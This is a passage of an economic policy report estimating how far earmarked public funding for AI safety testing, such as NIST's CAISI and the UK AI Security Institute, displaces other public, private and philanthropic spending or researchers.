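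The result for technical cooperation is more reliable than the one for sector programme aid. Countries received little sector programme aid, and removing a single country could move the education estimate from $1.21 to 82 cents or $1.51. When Van de Sijpe compared each year only with the one before, the gain from this aid disappeared. Some health economists accept that researchers should separate the two kinds of aid but think he underestimated displacement.

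An analyst of safety institutes could make the same mistake. If another department lends an institute computing time or pays some of its staff, the institute can test more models without its own recorded spending rising. An analyst who compared all the support the institute receives with that recorded spending would wrongly find displacement.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who gets the money and how long researchers follow it, but the size of the grant relative to existing spending also matters. Most school districts spend far more from local taxes than they receive under Title I, so they have plenty of their own money to withdraw. States were spending almost nothing on tobacco control before the settlement, so any settlement money they spent on it had to be additional. The 80 cents of each dollar that went elsewhere never reached tobacco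 control. Knight notes that the Big Dig grants may have been so generous that Massachusetts would not have added its own money, in which case the grants forced spending up and his argument about displacement would not apply.

Conditions attached to the money matter too, though less than their wording suggests. A matching rule works because a recipient that cuts its own contribution loses some of the grant. Feyzioglu and his co-authors pointed out that rules requiring recipients to maintain their own spending are hard to check. Federal law requires school districts to use Title I money to supplement their own funds, not replace them, but Gordon found that the effect on spending had still gone within three years. A district can hold its own spending flat in a year when it would otherwise have raised it, and a violation would be hard to prove. The 2009 stimulus law required governors to certify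 that they would keep up their planned transport spending. That may have contributed to the large effect Leduc and Wilson found, but nobody can separate it from everything else unusual about those years.

Publicity can help earmarked money reach its purpose where formal conditions do not. Inman cites research on Uganda, where only 15 cents of each dollar of national money for local schools reached them because district officials kept the rest for their own use. After the government publicised the amounts and village councils gained the power to monitor the spending, 85 cents reached the schools. Officials diverting money before it arrives is different from a school offsetting its grant, but both are easier when nobody monitors the money.

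### From grants to a legislature's own agency

Most of these studies examine grants from one government to another. An agency such as NIST differs from a town in some ways that increase displacement and others that reduce it, so an analyst should not assume that a displacement rate from these studies applies to an agency.

In the grant studies, much of the displaced money went back to residents as lower taxes. An agency cannot return money this way because it levies no general taxes. Money it withdraws from AI testing will mostly go to other work in the same account or stay unspent. The grant estimates are therefore of little use for predicting an agency's total spending, which depends on its appropriation.

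Grant studies also leave out whatever the national government cut to pay for the grant. Even Leduc and Wilson's estimate of $1.30 in highway spending per grant dollar is compatible with Congress having taken that dollar from railways. When a legislature funds its own agency, it sets both the earmark and the rest of the agency's budget, so it can reserve $15 million for AI testing while cutting the general research money that used to pay for it. Testing may then have no more money than before, even if the agency itself shifts nothing. States that dedicate a tax to schools can likewise cut the schools' general funding, and the evidence on dedicated taxes is on the whole less encouraging than the evidence on grants.

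Selection is probably as serious a problem for agencies as it was for highways. Legislators hear from agency managers before writing a budget, and tend to reserve money for work the managers or the administration already favour. The administration already wants to expand AI testing at NIST, so spending on it would probably rise after an earmark whether or not the earmark had any effect.

However, Singhal's argument about reputation applies well to an agency, because it returns to the same appropriations subcommittee every year, while a town council has no such relationship with Congress. Small, prominent programmes are also easier to monitor than a state's highway budget.

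All this makes it unlikely that an agency would offset an earmark dollar for dollar by withdrawing its own money from a young, closely watched programme. Doing so becomes easier as the programme gets older and the legislators who wanted it move on, and the school grants suggest that three years can be enough. The evidence is much weaker on what the legislature would have done with the money without the earmark, and the best available evidence on that comes from dedicated taxes. None of the studies measures an earmark for a research agency, and all of them report averages over many governments, so the displacement rate for one appropriation could be well outside the usual range.

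The table lists the conditions that matter most. Displacement here means displacement within the named programme or purpose.

| Condition | Effect on displacement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient already spends more on the purpose than the earmark provides | Raises it | Theory; school grants in Inman |
| The programme is new and has no other money | Lowers it | Tobacco control in Singhal |
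| The recipient was going to expand the programme anyway | Raises it, and makes it hard to see | The Big Dig in Knight |
| The same body sets the earmark and the rest of the budget | Probably raises it | Dedicated taxes in Crowley and Hoffer |
| Several budgets have passed since the money arrived | Raised it for school grants, but not for highways | Gordon's study; Leduc and Wilson |
| The recipient must match the money | Lowers it | Theory; probably highway grants |
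| The recipient must maintain its own spending | Lowers it only if someone can check the baseline | Gordon's study of Title I |
| The group that won the money is still lobbying | Probably lowers it | States that sued, in Singhal |
| Managers budget by changes from last year | May lower it | The experiment by Alekseev and colleagues |
| Outsiders can see where the money goes | Probably lowers it | Ugandan schools, in Inman |

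## Whether public research money displaces private funds and researchers

An earmark for AI safety can raise public spending but produce little extra research if companies and donors spend less in response, or if the researchers it pays for come from similar jobs elsewhere. Most of the studies in the previous section track money through government accounts, which would not show either effect. The best evidence on both comes from industrial and biomedical research.

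### How companies respond

Public research can replace a company's own research or make it more worthwhile, and economists have argued since the 1950s about which happens more often. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 million testing a new model for dangerous capabilities, and a public institute offers to do a quarter of the tests for free. The company can drop those tests and save $5 million. But if the institute finds weaknesses the company had missed, the company may spend more than $20 million in total because it has to fix them.

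*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results on research and development (R&D). Most were about contracts and grants from governments to manufacturers. In 11 of the 33, companies on balance cut their own spending when public money rose.

| Level of the study | Data from | Results showing a net cut | All results |
|---|---|---:|---:|
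| Company or smaller unit | United States | 7 | 12 |
| Company or smaller unit | Other countries | 2 | 7 |
| Industry or whole economy | United States | 2 | 9 |
| Industry or whole economy | Other countries | 0 | 5 |

Nearly half of the company-level results show a cut in private research spending, compared with a seventh of those for whole industries or economies. Part of this gap may be real, because other companies may spend money building on a discovery made under a public contract, and a study of the contract holder alone would miss that. But the broader studies also tend to overstate how much public money raises private spending. A promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also raise researchers' pay, so that companies spend more without doing more research. David and colleagues doubted that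 a single right answer exists, and warned that counting results for and against isn't very informative.

One dispute shows how much the estimated effect depends on the comparison. Levy and Terleckyj found that each dollar the American government spent on research led companies to spend 27 cents of their own. Lichtenberg replied that products sold to the federal government need more research than other products, so companies with federal customers would do more research anyway. Once he allowed for this, the effect disappeared, although he left out other influences on private spending that Levy and Terleckyj had included.

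The effect can also take years to appear. Toole compared public biomedical research with drug companies' spending in seven fields of medicine over 15 years. When the stock of public basic research in a field grew by 1 per cent, companies raised their spending there by about half a per cent, but only after six to eight years. An evaluator who looked for a company response to a new AI safety programme after two years could easily find none.

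### Defence budgets and other later evidence

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5 per cent. They compared industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France. To find changes in public money that were unrelated to an industry's own prospects, they used predicted changes in defence research, since governments expand defence budgets mainly for military and political reasons.

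Another study of French companies, *Additionality or crowding out* (2016), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that public support either left companies' own spending unchanged or reduced it, with larger reductions where subsidies were medium to high. The two studies examined different kinds of support. A defence contract pays for something the government wants and may buy later, while a general subsidy often supports a project the company chose itself and is more likely to have been planning already.

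*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016) pooled many evaluations and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. It concluded that subsidies do not displace company spending, but found no sign that they draw in much more of it. For subsidies paid to companies, a reasonable starting assumption is therefore that displacement is near zero across company research as a whole.

American appropriations are a closer test for AI safety earmarks. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) reviewed every large postwar change in research appropriations at five agencies (NIST was not among them) and kept those that seemed unrelated to economic conditions. Private research spending rose only slightly after an increase in civilian research money. It rose more after an increase in defence research money, but the gain later reversed. That reversal is a reason for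 caution about the defence result of Moretti and colleagues, although the two studies cover different countries and use different methods.

A public safety institute mostly tests models and publishes methods. It gives AI companies little money, so the evidence on subsidies is less relevant to it than Toole's study or the civilian results of Fieldhouse and Mertens, which point to a small, slow increase in private funding.

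They also count all private research together. If a public institute develops a cheap way to measure how reliable a model is, companies may sell more models and spend the proceeds on making them more capable. Total private research would rise, which would look like crowding in, but AI safety work might not have grown. An analyst who wants to attribute company safety spending to an earmark needs evidence about that spending, such as the number of staff a company assigns to testing before and after the institute starts work.

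### The British claim of £2 for every public pound

In the October 2025 plan that gives the AI Security Institute £60 million a year, DSIT states that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research on average. The research behind that figure does not support doubling the institute's £240 million to conclude that it will bring in £480 million from companies.

The figure comes from Oxford Economics' *The relationship between public and private R&D funding* (2020), which the government commissioned. It used data on OECD countries, some of it dating back to the 1960s, to estimate how private research responds to public research across a whole economy. Each public pound led to between £0.41 and £0.74 of private research in the same year. The total grew to between £1.96 and £2.34 in the long run, most of it within five years and nearly all within about 15.

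The estimate has changed a lot over time. According to CaSE's *BIS may be understating the returns on investing in R&D* (2015), the business department was then using £0.85, and new research it had commissioned suggested £1.13 to £1.60. NCUB's *Unlocking growth*, from a body that promotes links between universities and business, puts the long-run figure at £3.09 to £4.02. DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) acknowledges this higher estimate but keeps the £2 until better long-term data are available. The official figure has more than doubled in ten years, and NCUB's is more than 50% higher still, so the estimate is too uncertain to add to a budget.

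Oxford Economics measured percentages and then converted them into pounds. If a 1 per cent rise in public research raises private research by *e* per cent, then

extra private pounds per public pound = *e* × (private research spending ÷ public research spending).

In the long run *e* was between 1.01 and 1.32, and the pound figures imply that private research across the whole British economy was a little under twice as large as public research. Suppose that companies spend £10 for every public pound in one field and 50p in another. If *e* is one in both, an extra public pound brings £10 of extra private research in the first field and 50p in the second, only because companies were already spending more in the first. Nobody has published an agreed figure for private spending on AI safety, so even an analyst who trusted the percentage could not convert it into pounds.

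The percentage may differ for AI safety too. Oxford Economics tried to estimate separate effects for different industries but got no robust results. It also could not tell whether money for universities or money for businesses drew in more private funding. Across countries, the long-run effect ranged from £1.21 in Spain to £3.16 in Japan. Oxford Economics advises caution in applying its results to future policy, because public support and the way companies do research have both changed over the decades the study covers.

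DSIT's other headline number is the £8 of net benefits that it attributes to the average public pound. It says that this figure holds only for large portfolios that represent the full range of British civil research, and that officials do not use it to value individual programmes. The £8 is calculated partly from the private money that public research draws in, so the same limit should apply to the £2. The £8 estimate also allows for the possibility that companies pay for some of their extra research by cutting other investment. Claims that public money "leveraged" £2 usually leave that cost out.

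The average is good evidence that British public research as a whole does not displace private research. An earmark for AI safety could still displace it, or could attract far more than £2, and the average is little help in predicting which.

### Universities and private donors

A donor may give less to an organisation that already has public money, and the organisation may also stop asking for donations. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied thousands of American charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents per dollar granted, almost entirely because charities that received grants spent less on fundraising.

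Universities seem to behave differently. Payne found in earlier work that an extra dollar of federal research money brought American research universities about 65 cents more in private gifts. A federal grant may persuade donors that a laboratory does good work, which they cannot easily judge for themselves. A university also keeps its fundraising office open whether or not one department wins a grant.

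These results suggest that private funders may respond to public money for AI safety in opposite ways depending on who receives it. A small non-profit that wins a government testing contract may stop applying to foundations, while a university laboratory may find it easier to raise money. But even a large fall in the non-profit's donations can have little effect on AI safety as a whole, because a foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety will probably give that money to another safety group. The analyst therefore needs to find out what the foundation did with the money, as well as how much the grantee's donations fell. Total AI safety work falls only when money leaves the field, like the gift to the museum in this report's first example.

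Other public funders can respond too. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that state and local governments gradually built more public infrastructure after federal civilian research money increased, with the largest increases in schools and universities. They also cite work by Babina and others showing that cuts in federal grants led university researchers to publish less and start fewer high-technology businesses, so other funders evidently did not fully replace the lost grants.

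A comparison of individual scientists supports the same conclusion. The economist Kyle Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites proposals on topics it chooses. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019), his summary of the work, compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The scientists who won funding published more than those who didn't, and on subjects closer to what NIH had asked for. This difference should not have appeared if the losers had found the same money elsewhere.

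### Grants that several funders pay for

Some AI safety programmes combine public and private money from the start. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, and the private grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) opened a $20 million grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The programme funds university research on making systems that use machine learning, such as robots, reliably safe.

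Each partner in such a programme can claim that its money drew in the other's, and both claims are true if neither would have gone ahead alone. But adding the claims would double-count the money, crediting the partners with $40 million of research from a $20 million fund.

How much the programme added depends on what each partner would have paid for without it. The table uses an illustrative contribution of $10 million from each partner.

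| NSF would otherwise have funded | The donor would otherwise have funded | Gain for AI safety |
|---|---|---:|
| Other computer science | Other causes | $20 million |
| Other computer science | Other AI safety work | $10 million |
| Similar safety research | Other causes | $10 million |
| Similar safety research | Other AI safety work | $0 |

Open Philanthropy was a leading charitable funder of AI safety, so it would probably have spent its share on other safety work. NSF would more likely have spent most of its share on other computer science. A gain of up to $10 million is therefore the most plausible of the four, with the money coming at the expense of computer scientists in other fields. The true gain was probably somewhat smaller, because some of the winning projects might have been funded through NSF's other support for research on proving that software and automated machines behave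 as intended.

The donor may still have had good reasons to join. NSF can reach professors who would never apply to a charity interested in AI risk, and its reviewers can judge technical proposals that a small foundation could not. But these benefits come from spending the donor's money differently and would not increase the amount spent.

Britain's AI Security Institute runs a similar scheme with more partners, the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The partners included UKRI, the Canadian safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI joined in February 2026, and the fund grew to about £27 million.

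Part of the £27 million is public money that may already be included in the budgets of the British institute, UKRI and the Canadian institute, so adding the total to those budgets could count some of it twice. If a partner's share came out of a fixed public budget, it displaced other work in that budget. Computing time contributed by a cloud company needs to be treated separately, because its list price can be much higher than what the company gives up, especially if the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

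The AI companies' contributions are small compared with their research budgets, so the companies are unlikely to have cut their own safety teams to pay for them. Without the fund, they would more likely have given the money to other outside researchers or made no grants with it. Comparing each company's other grants to outside researchers before and after it joined would help show which. If OpenAI's other grants fell by as much as it put into the fund, the main change was that a public institute now chose the projects.

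The effect of money that arrives after researchers have applied can be unusually easy to assess. Suppose reviewers approve 60 proposals, the fund can afford 40, and a new partner then pays for the other 20. The fund's list shows which projects it would have turned down without the new money. To estimate the gain, the analyst still has to find out how many of the 20 would have gone ahead with money from elsewhere. What happened to rejected applicants in earlier rounds would be a useful guide.

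Official figures on co-investment often don't account for what companies would have raised without public money. DSIT reports that small companies in a £139 million partnership programme went on to raise £851 million, about £6 for each public pound. But the programme worked with investors, who choose companies they expect to grow, and such companies would have raised some money anyway. The £6 would measure crowding in only if they would otherwise have raised nothing.

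### When extra money raises pay

Most of the studies so far measure spending, but an earmark is supposed to buy research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that changes in spending and in research can differ a lot. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of people able to do research changes slowly because training takes years. When the government spends more, employers compete for existing researchers, and much of the money goes into higher pay. Using American data, Goolsbee found that scientists' wages rose clearly when government research spending rose, particularly in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such increases, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the work.

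Suppose that a field has 500 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year. Public programmes employ 200 of them for $40 million and companies employ 300 for $60 million. The government then adds $10 million, which raises total spending by 10 per cent to $110 million. This would pay for 50 more researchers at the old rate, but that many are not available. Employers compete for researchers and pay rises by 3.8 per cent to about $207,500, which attracts 30 people into the field. The amount of research therefore grows by 6 per cent, less than the 10 per cent increase in spending.

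About $6.2 million of the extra $10 million pays the 30 newcomers, and the other $3.8 million raises the pay of the original 500. If companies hold their budgets at $60 million, they can now afford only about 289 researchers, 11 fewer than before. The government would correctly report that its programmes had gained 41 researchers, but 11 of them are people the companies could no longer afford. A study of spending would find no crowding out, because the companies would still be spending $60 million.

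The companies could instead raise their budgets and keep all 300 researchers. If the supply of researchers responds to pay as before, pay would rise to about $209,700, and the companies would spend $2.9 million more for the same amount of research. A study of spending would report that $10 million of public money had drawn in $2.9 million of private money. David and colleagues point out that results like Goolsbee's imply this error in studies of whole economies, where higher pay is mistaken for more research. The British estimate of £2 comes from that kind of study, so some of the private spending it records could be higher pay. Oxford Economics does, however, list rising pay among the ways public research can crowd out private research.

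How much pay rises depends on how many more researchers a higher salary attracts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the number of researchers for each 1 per cent increase in pay. If the elasticity is *s*, a share *s*/(1 + *s*) of a small increase in total spending goes to hiring more researchers, and the remaining 1/(1 + *s*) goes to higher pay. In the example, *s* is a little over 1.5. If it were 0.5, only a third of the money would go to hiring more researchers.

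Goolsbee estimates that ignoring the effect on researchers' pay can make research policy look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it is. If so, a programme that appeared to buy 10 per cent more research would have bought between 6.7 and 7.7 per cent more. The 6 per cent in the example is slightly below this range. His evidence concerns large defence programmes that employed a substantial part of some professions. A $10 million programme spread over a large profession would hardly affect pay.

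### The cost of changing a scientist's subject

Research money can also attract people who already have research jobs in other subjects, but moving them is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to estimate how much extra money a topic must offer before scientists will apply to work on it, and found that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount. The working paper put this at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). These figures imply a starting budget of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract does not repeat the estimate, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

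The move may not last, either. In his LSE summary, Myers reports that the changes in how much the winners published and on what subjects faded after four to five years. He suggests that a permanent change of focus might require much more money.

If switching is this expensive, the applicants who cost least to attract to a new AI safety grant are people whose work is already close to the topic. A computer scientist who studies why image classifiers fail may need to change only the introduction to a proposal. Much of the research the programme funds might therefore have happened without it, even though the programme will fill easily and its projects will all look relevant. Paying someone to move from an unrelated subject adds more to AI safety research but costs more per project. An analyst can check which happened by comparing what the winners published before and after their grants.

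Myers also reports that the scientists who pursued targeted grants appear to have been more productive, which may more than offset the cost of attracting them. Biomedical scientists may also be harder to move than machine-learning researchers, who can often apply the same programming skills and hardware to a new question without building a new laboratory. His estimates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the cost of moving someone into AI safety, at least for technical work on models.

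### Recruiting for a public safety institute

CAISI has advertised senior technical posts at about $144,000 to $169,000 a year. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, and civil service pay rules make it hard for a federal agency to raise its offer in response. Goolsbee's effect would therefore show up less in CAISI's salaries than in unfilled posts or in payments to contractors that can match market salaries.

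NIST's unspent AI money from 2025 is weak evidence of such a shortage, given its staffing figures. Michael Kratsios's testimony in July 2026 did not settle the question either, because he did not say whether CAISI could hire more people at its current pay. Records of how many posts the centre advertised, how long they stayed open and how many candidates turned down an offer would be much better evidence.

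If the money is spent on staff, it could have a noticeable effect in such a small field. If half of the proposed $16.1 million increase for CAISI went to hiring people at the top of the advertised salary range, with an extra third of salary for pensions and other costs, it would employ about 36 more people. The much larger British institute has 100 or so technical staff.

CAISI's low pay makes its recruits more likely to come from universities and non-profits than from AI companies. Someone earning $600,000 at an AI company would give up most of that income by joining, while a university researcher or an evaluator at a non-profit may lose little or even gain. Many of these recruits will have worked on AI safety already, so a modest public salary can displace more safety work than a high one. If CAISI could afford to hire people away from teams that build more capable models, fewer of its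 recruits would leave a gap in safety research.

The gap also depends on whether the old employers replace the people who leave. Suppose an institute hires ten people, three new to AI safety and seven from other jobs in the field. If nobody fills those seven jobs, the field has gained three people. If the old employers fill four of them with newcomers, it has gained seven. Wealthy companies can usually refill a post, but a university laboratory that loses the only person who understands its equipment may have to end the project.

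Official employment statistics have no separate category for AI safety researchers, so they do not show how large the workforce is or how people move within it. An analyst can partly fill this gap for a single institute by using public career profiles to find each recruit's previous job, then checking whether the old employer advertised it again. The results could be incomplete because staff who work on security often keep their profiles brief.

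Moving a researcher into government can be worthwhile even if it adds no one to the field. A public institute may have access to unreleased models or classified information about threats that a university lacks, so the same person may learn more there. Showing this would require evidence about the value of the work, which the number of recruits doesn't measure.

### Whether public money enlarges the supply

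The usual reply to Goolsbee is that a shortage of researchers is temporary. Higher pay and more jobs encourage students to enter the field, and many research grants pay for their training directly. Fieldhouse and Mertens give this reply some support. After increases in American civilian research money, more people earned doctorates in science and engineering, and the number of researchers rose.

How quickly this happens depends on what the money buys. Romer (2001) argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that American policy had mostly increased the demand for scientists and engineers while neglecting the supply. A grant that pays for three doctoral students adds to supply after about five years. Hiring a senior evaluator adds to demand immediately and trains people only if the evaluator has junior colleagues. The administration's request for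 CAISI would do little for supply, since only $0.8 million of the increase is for grants, although the centre's junior staff will also learn on the job.

Many people already know how to build and test machine-learning models, and some enter AI safety work after a fellowship of only a few months. The supply of competent junior researchers may therefore respond to new funding within a year or two, faster than in physics or aeronautical engineering. Experienced people who can design a research programme and supervise newcomers will remain scarce for longer, and a rapid increase in junior posts could make that shortage worse.

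In the example of the 500 researchers, the government's extra $10 million would buy a full 10 per cent more research only if training added 50 people willing to work for the old salary of $200,000. Until then, part of the money would go to higher pay. Research per dollar would therefore be lowest if measured in the first year, whereas the effect of the school grants was strongest at the start and then disappeared.

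The new researchers also need jobs after their training. NIH's budget doubled in the years up to 2003 and then stayed roughly flat in cash terms, so people who had entered biomedical research during the growth competed for funding that lost value to inflation each year. A public programme that grows quickly and then stops growing can train more researchers than it can support. AI companies could employ many of those trained in AI safety, but some would probably work on making models more capable, so part of the public money would have trained people for a different kind of research.

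## Estimating displacement for one appropriation

To estimate a displacement rate for a single earmark, an analyst has to combine evidence about that earmark with averages for other kinds of public money. The requested increase for CAISI is a good example because NIST published so much detail about it. For fiscal 2027, the administration wants to add $16.1 million to the centre's $11 million. Congress has not decided, so the analyst has to assume an outcome. The simplest assumption is that Congress grants the full amount and tells NIST to spend at least $27 million on the centre.

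### Choosing the baseline

The same $27 million can count as $16 million of new money or as none, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline for fiscal 2027 | Centre's budget in the baseline | New money | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Last year's sum | $11.0 million | $16.1 million | How much did the budget change? |
| Last year's sum plus inflation | $11.2 million | $15.9 million | How much more can the centre buy? |
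| The administration's request | $27.1 million | $0 | What did Congress change? |
| NIST's likely choice without instructions | $14 million (judgement) | $13 million | How much did the earmark add? |

Last year's amount is the easiest baseline to check, provided that both figures come from the same source. Comparing NIST's $27 million with the $10 million that FedScoop reports for 2026 would add $1 million to the apparent increase, which may only reflect a difference in counting. Inflation matters little over one year, since NIST allows only 1.7 per cent for it in the AI line, but it matters when a budget stays flat for several years.

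The administration's request is the right baseline for judging what Congress did. If Congress grants the request, a group that lobbied only Congress would have to show that members would otherwise have refused it. The choice of baseline can determine whether an appropriation counts as an increase or a cut. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratories and Congress provided $843.9 million, according to a March presentation by Gates and Szakal. That was $136.7 million more than the request but $13.3 million less than the year before.

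Displacement can be measured only against the last baseline in the table, which nobody can observe once the earmark has passed, so the $14 million is a judgement. NIST kept the centre at about the same size for three years, even though it left $12.8 million of its AI money uncommitted in 2025, so expanding the centre was apparently not urgent. But the administration wants more testing, and NIST could have moved a few million dollars from its other AI research. A reasonable range is $11 million to $19 million. To reach $19 million from AI money alone, NIST would have had to take about a sixth of the budget for that other research.

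### Tracing the decision

NIST submits a budget request to the Commerce Department, which then settles its own request with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before Congress sees it. On 27 March 2026, Gates and Szakal listed the department's stage as complete and OMB's as still in progress. The request came out in April, so the amount for CAISI may have changed in the few weeks before its release.

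The likely displacement depends on who proposed the increase. If NIST asked for it under a fixed laboratory total, the money came from other laboratory work. If OMB added the money to carry out the president's AI Action Plan, which NIST cites as the reason for the expansion, the total may have risen to cover it. Agencies rarely release the drafts that would show which happened, so an analyst will usually have to ask people who worked on them.

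The next step is to look for a named offset, a cut that the agency links to a particular increase. The 2027 request lists nine laboratory cuts and one increase but does not link any of the cuts to the increase. NIST came closer to naming an offset in 2026, when Gates and Szakal wrote that it would protect emerging technologies, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, and spread the reduced appropriation across its other work. The laboratory total fell by $13.3 million that year, but the lines that shrank lost a combined $62.6 million. Unless NIST's new categories distort the comparison, most of what those lines lost went to quantum science, biotechnology and AI. This is fairly good evidence that once Congress has fixed the total, NIST increases funding for its priorities by cutting its other laboratory work.

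A promise to protect a field is much weaker evidence. In June, Gates and Szakal listed quantum science and biotechnology among the investments that NIST would protect in 2027, but the request cuts quantum science by 32 per cent and biotechnology by 35 per cent.

Who could have added money for CAISI from outside the bill depends on when the bill's total was set. The House Appropriations Committee's April summary of the subcommittee's bill gives the same total as its summary for the full committee, so a member who wanted to add money for CAISI between those stages would have had to take it from something else in the bill.

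According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill set the laboratory total only $3.8 million below the administration's request, while adding $449.6 million for the manufacturing programme and congressionally directed projects combined. House appropriators therefore funded their members' priorities and left the laboratory total almost unchanged. An increase for CAISI would probably have to fit inside that total, though the Senate could still change it. By mid-November, the Senate appropriations chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when her committee would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

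An analyst should not treat the cuts in a budget request as the spending an earmark displaced, because Congress may reject them. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that appropriators mostly ignored the cuts proposed for fiscal 2026. The administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 57 per cent, but the final bill cut it by about 3 per cent. If Congress restores most of the laboratory money in 2027 too, the CAISI increase will displace whatever Congress would otherwise have restored, which may not match the nine cuts on NIST's list.

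### Comparing similar lines

Budget lines that received no increase can help an analyst estimate what would have happened to AI funding without one. The best comparisons are close to AI in subject and had no unusual change the year before. The analyst should also check that Congress had not set a minimum for those lines.

NIST's cybersecurity line is a reasonable comparison for AI because its budget was flat in 2026. The request raises AI by 28 per cent above its inflation-adjusted base and cuts cybersecurity by 5 per cent. If AI had been cut at the same rate as cybersecurity, it would have lost $2.9 million. It gains $16 million instead, so on this comparison the administration's decision added $18.9 million to AI. Using quantum science as the comparison gives $34.4 million, but it is a worse match because the requested cut only reverses an unusual increase in 2026.

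Both figures may be too high, because these lines come out of the same total as AI. If the administration moves $5 million between two lines that have $50 million each, they end up $10 million apart, twice what the favoured line gained. A programme funded through another appropriations bill would avoid most of this problem but would probably resemble AI testing less.

The comparison is more useful for judging what NIST would have done without instructions. Even fields that the administration called priorities lost money, so NIST would have had trouble finding much extra for CAISI. This supports a baseline for the centre nearer $11 million than $27 million.

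### Why a few years of data are not enough

An analyst may be tempted to estimate the displacement rate by regression, which fits a line through past years:

other AI spending = *a* − *d* × earmark + error.

Here *a* is a constant and *d* is the displacement rate. Suppose an agency has the following record, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Earmark for AI testing | Other AI spending |
|---|---:|---:|
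| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 10 | 38 |
| 4 | 10 | 42 |
| 5 | 26 | 37 |

Other AI spending averaged $41 million in the first four years and was $4 million lower in the fifth, when the earmark was $16 million higher. The estimate of *d* is therefore 4/16, or 25 per cent. But other spending also varied by several million dollars in years when the earmark did not change. This makes the estimate uncertain, with a standard error of 18 percentage points. With only five observations, the usual 95 per cent range extends 3.18 standard errors either way, compared with about two in a large sample. The range is therefore −32 per cent to 82 per cent, so these data are compatible with the earmark having raised other AI spending by about a third of its value or displaced about four fifths of its value.

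One late contract can change the estimate. If $4 million of the fifth year's other spending had been delayed until the sixth year, the estimate would have been 50 per cent. NIST left three times as much AI money uncommitted in 2025.

Adding controls widens the range. If the analyst also controls for the agency's total budget and a steady trend, the regression has four unknowns and five observations, and the range extends 12.7 standard errors either way. Treating NIST's individual laboratory lines as separate observations does not help, because they share a total, so a rise in one tends to force a fall in another.

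CAISI's own record is even less useful. According to FedScoop, it received $10 million in each of its first three years, and a regression cannot show how other spending responds to an earmark that never changes. The earmark might change for the first time in fiscal 2027, but the administration has also proposed cutting the laboratories by 14 per cent that year. A regression would attribute the effects of that cut to the change in CAISI's earmark.

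### NIST's forecast of what it would do without the money

The request forecasts that NIST would publish eight rapid testing and evaluation reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. From 2029, it would publish twelve with the increase and five without it. The forecast without the increase implies that the centre would stay at about its present size. If so, nearly all of the $16.1 million would be additional for the centre.

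An agency requesting money is an unreliable source on what it would do without that money. NIST justifies the increase by the gap between its forecasts with and without the money, so it benefits from a low forecast for the second case. If Congress grants the request, NIST will never have to defend that forecast, because nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The forecast also depends on NIST's own choices, since its managers could move money into testing if Congress refused, but saying so in the request would weaken their argument for more.

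NIST may also have simply scaled the number of reports with the centre's budget and allowed two years for hiring. The increase would multiply the budget by about 2.5, and NIST forecasts 2.4 times as many reports from 2029. In 2027 the four extra reports would cost about $4.0 million each, compared with $2.8 million each for the four that the existing budget pays for. The higher cost is plausible for a centre recruiting new staff, but it isn't evidence for or against displacement.

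The number of published reports has since become a poor measure of testing. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, two months after NIST submitted its request. The centre could spend $27 million on useful tests in 2027 and publish none of the results. The number of completed tests, including unpublished ones, would be a better measure if NIST disclosed it.

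### From the published range to an estimate

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, makes similar judgements about whether someone else would have paid for a health programme. Its *The fungibility question* puts the chance that another large funder would replace GiveWell's money for malaria prevention at 20 per cent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 per cent in Togo. When a reader asked where such numbers came from, Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", and that GiveWell uses a single best guess because it has to decide on grants. GiveWell also publishes a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

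That is a sensible way to record a displacement rate, but a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile should miss the true rate half the time. The ranges in the next table are wider and are meant to include the true rate about four times in five. Every rate is an estimate based on judgement and applies to the first year of the increase.

| Level | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAISI | 0% | 20% | 50% |
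| All AI work at NIST | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| All NIST laboratory work | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| The whole Commerce, Justice and Science bill | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| AI safety work inside and outside government | 5% | 30% | 65% |

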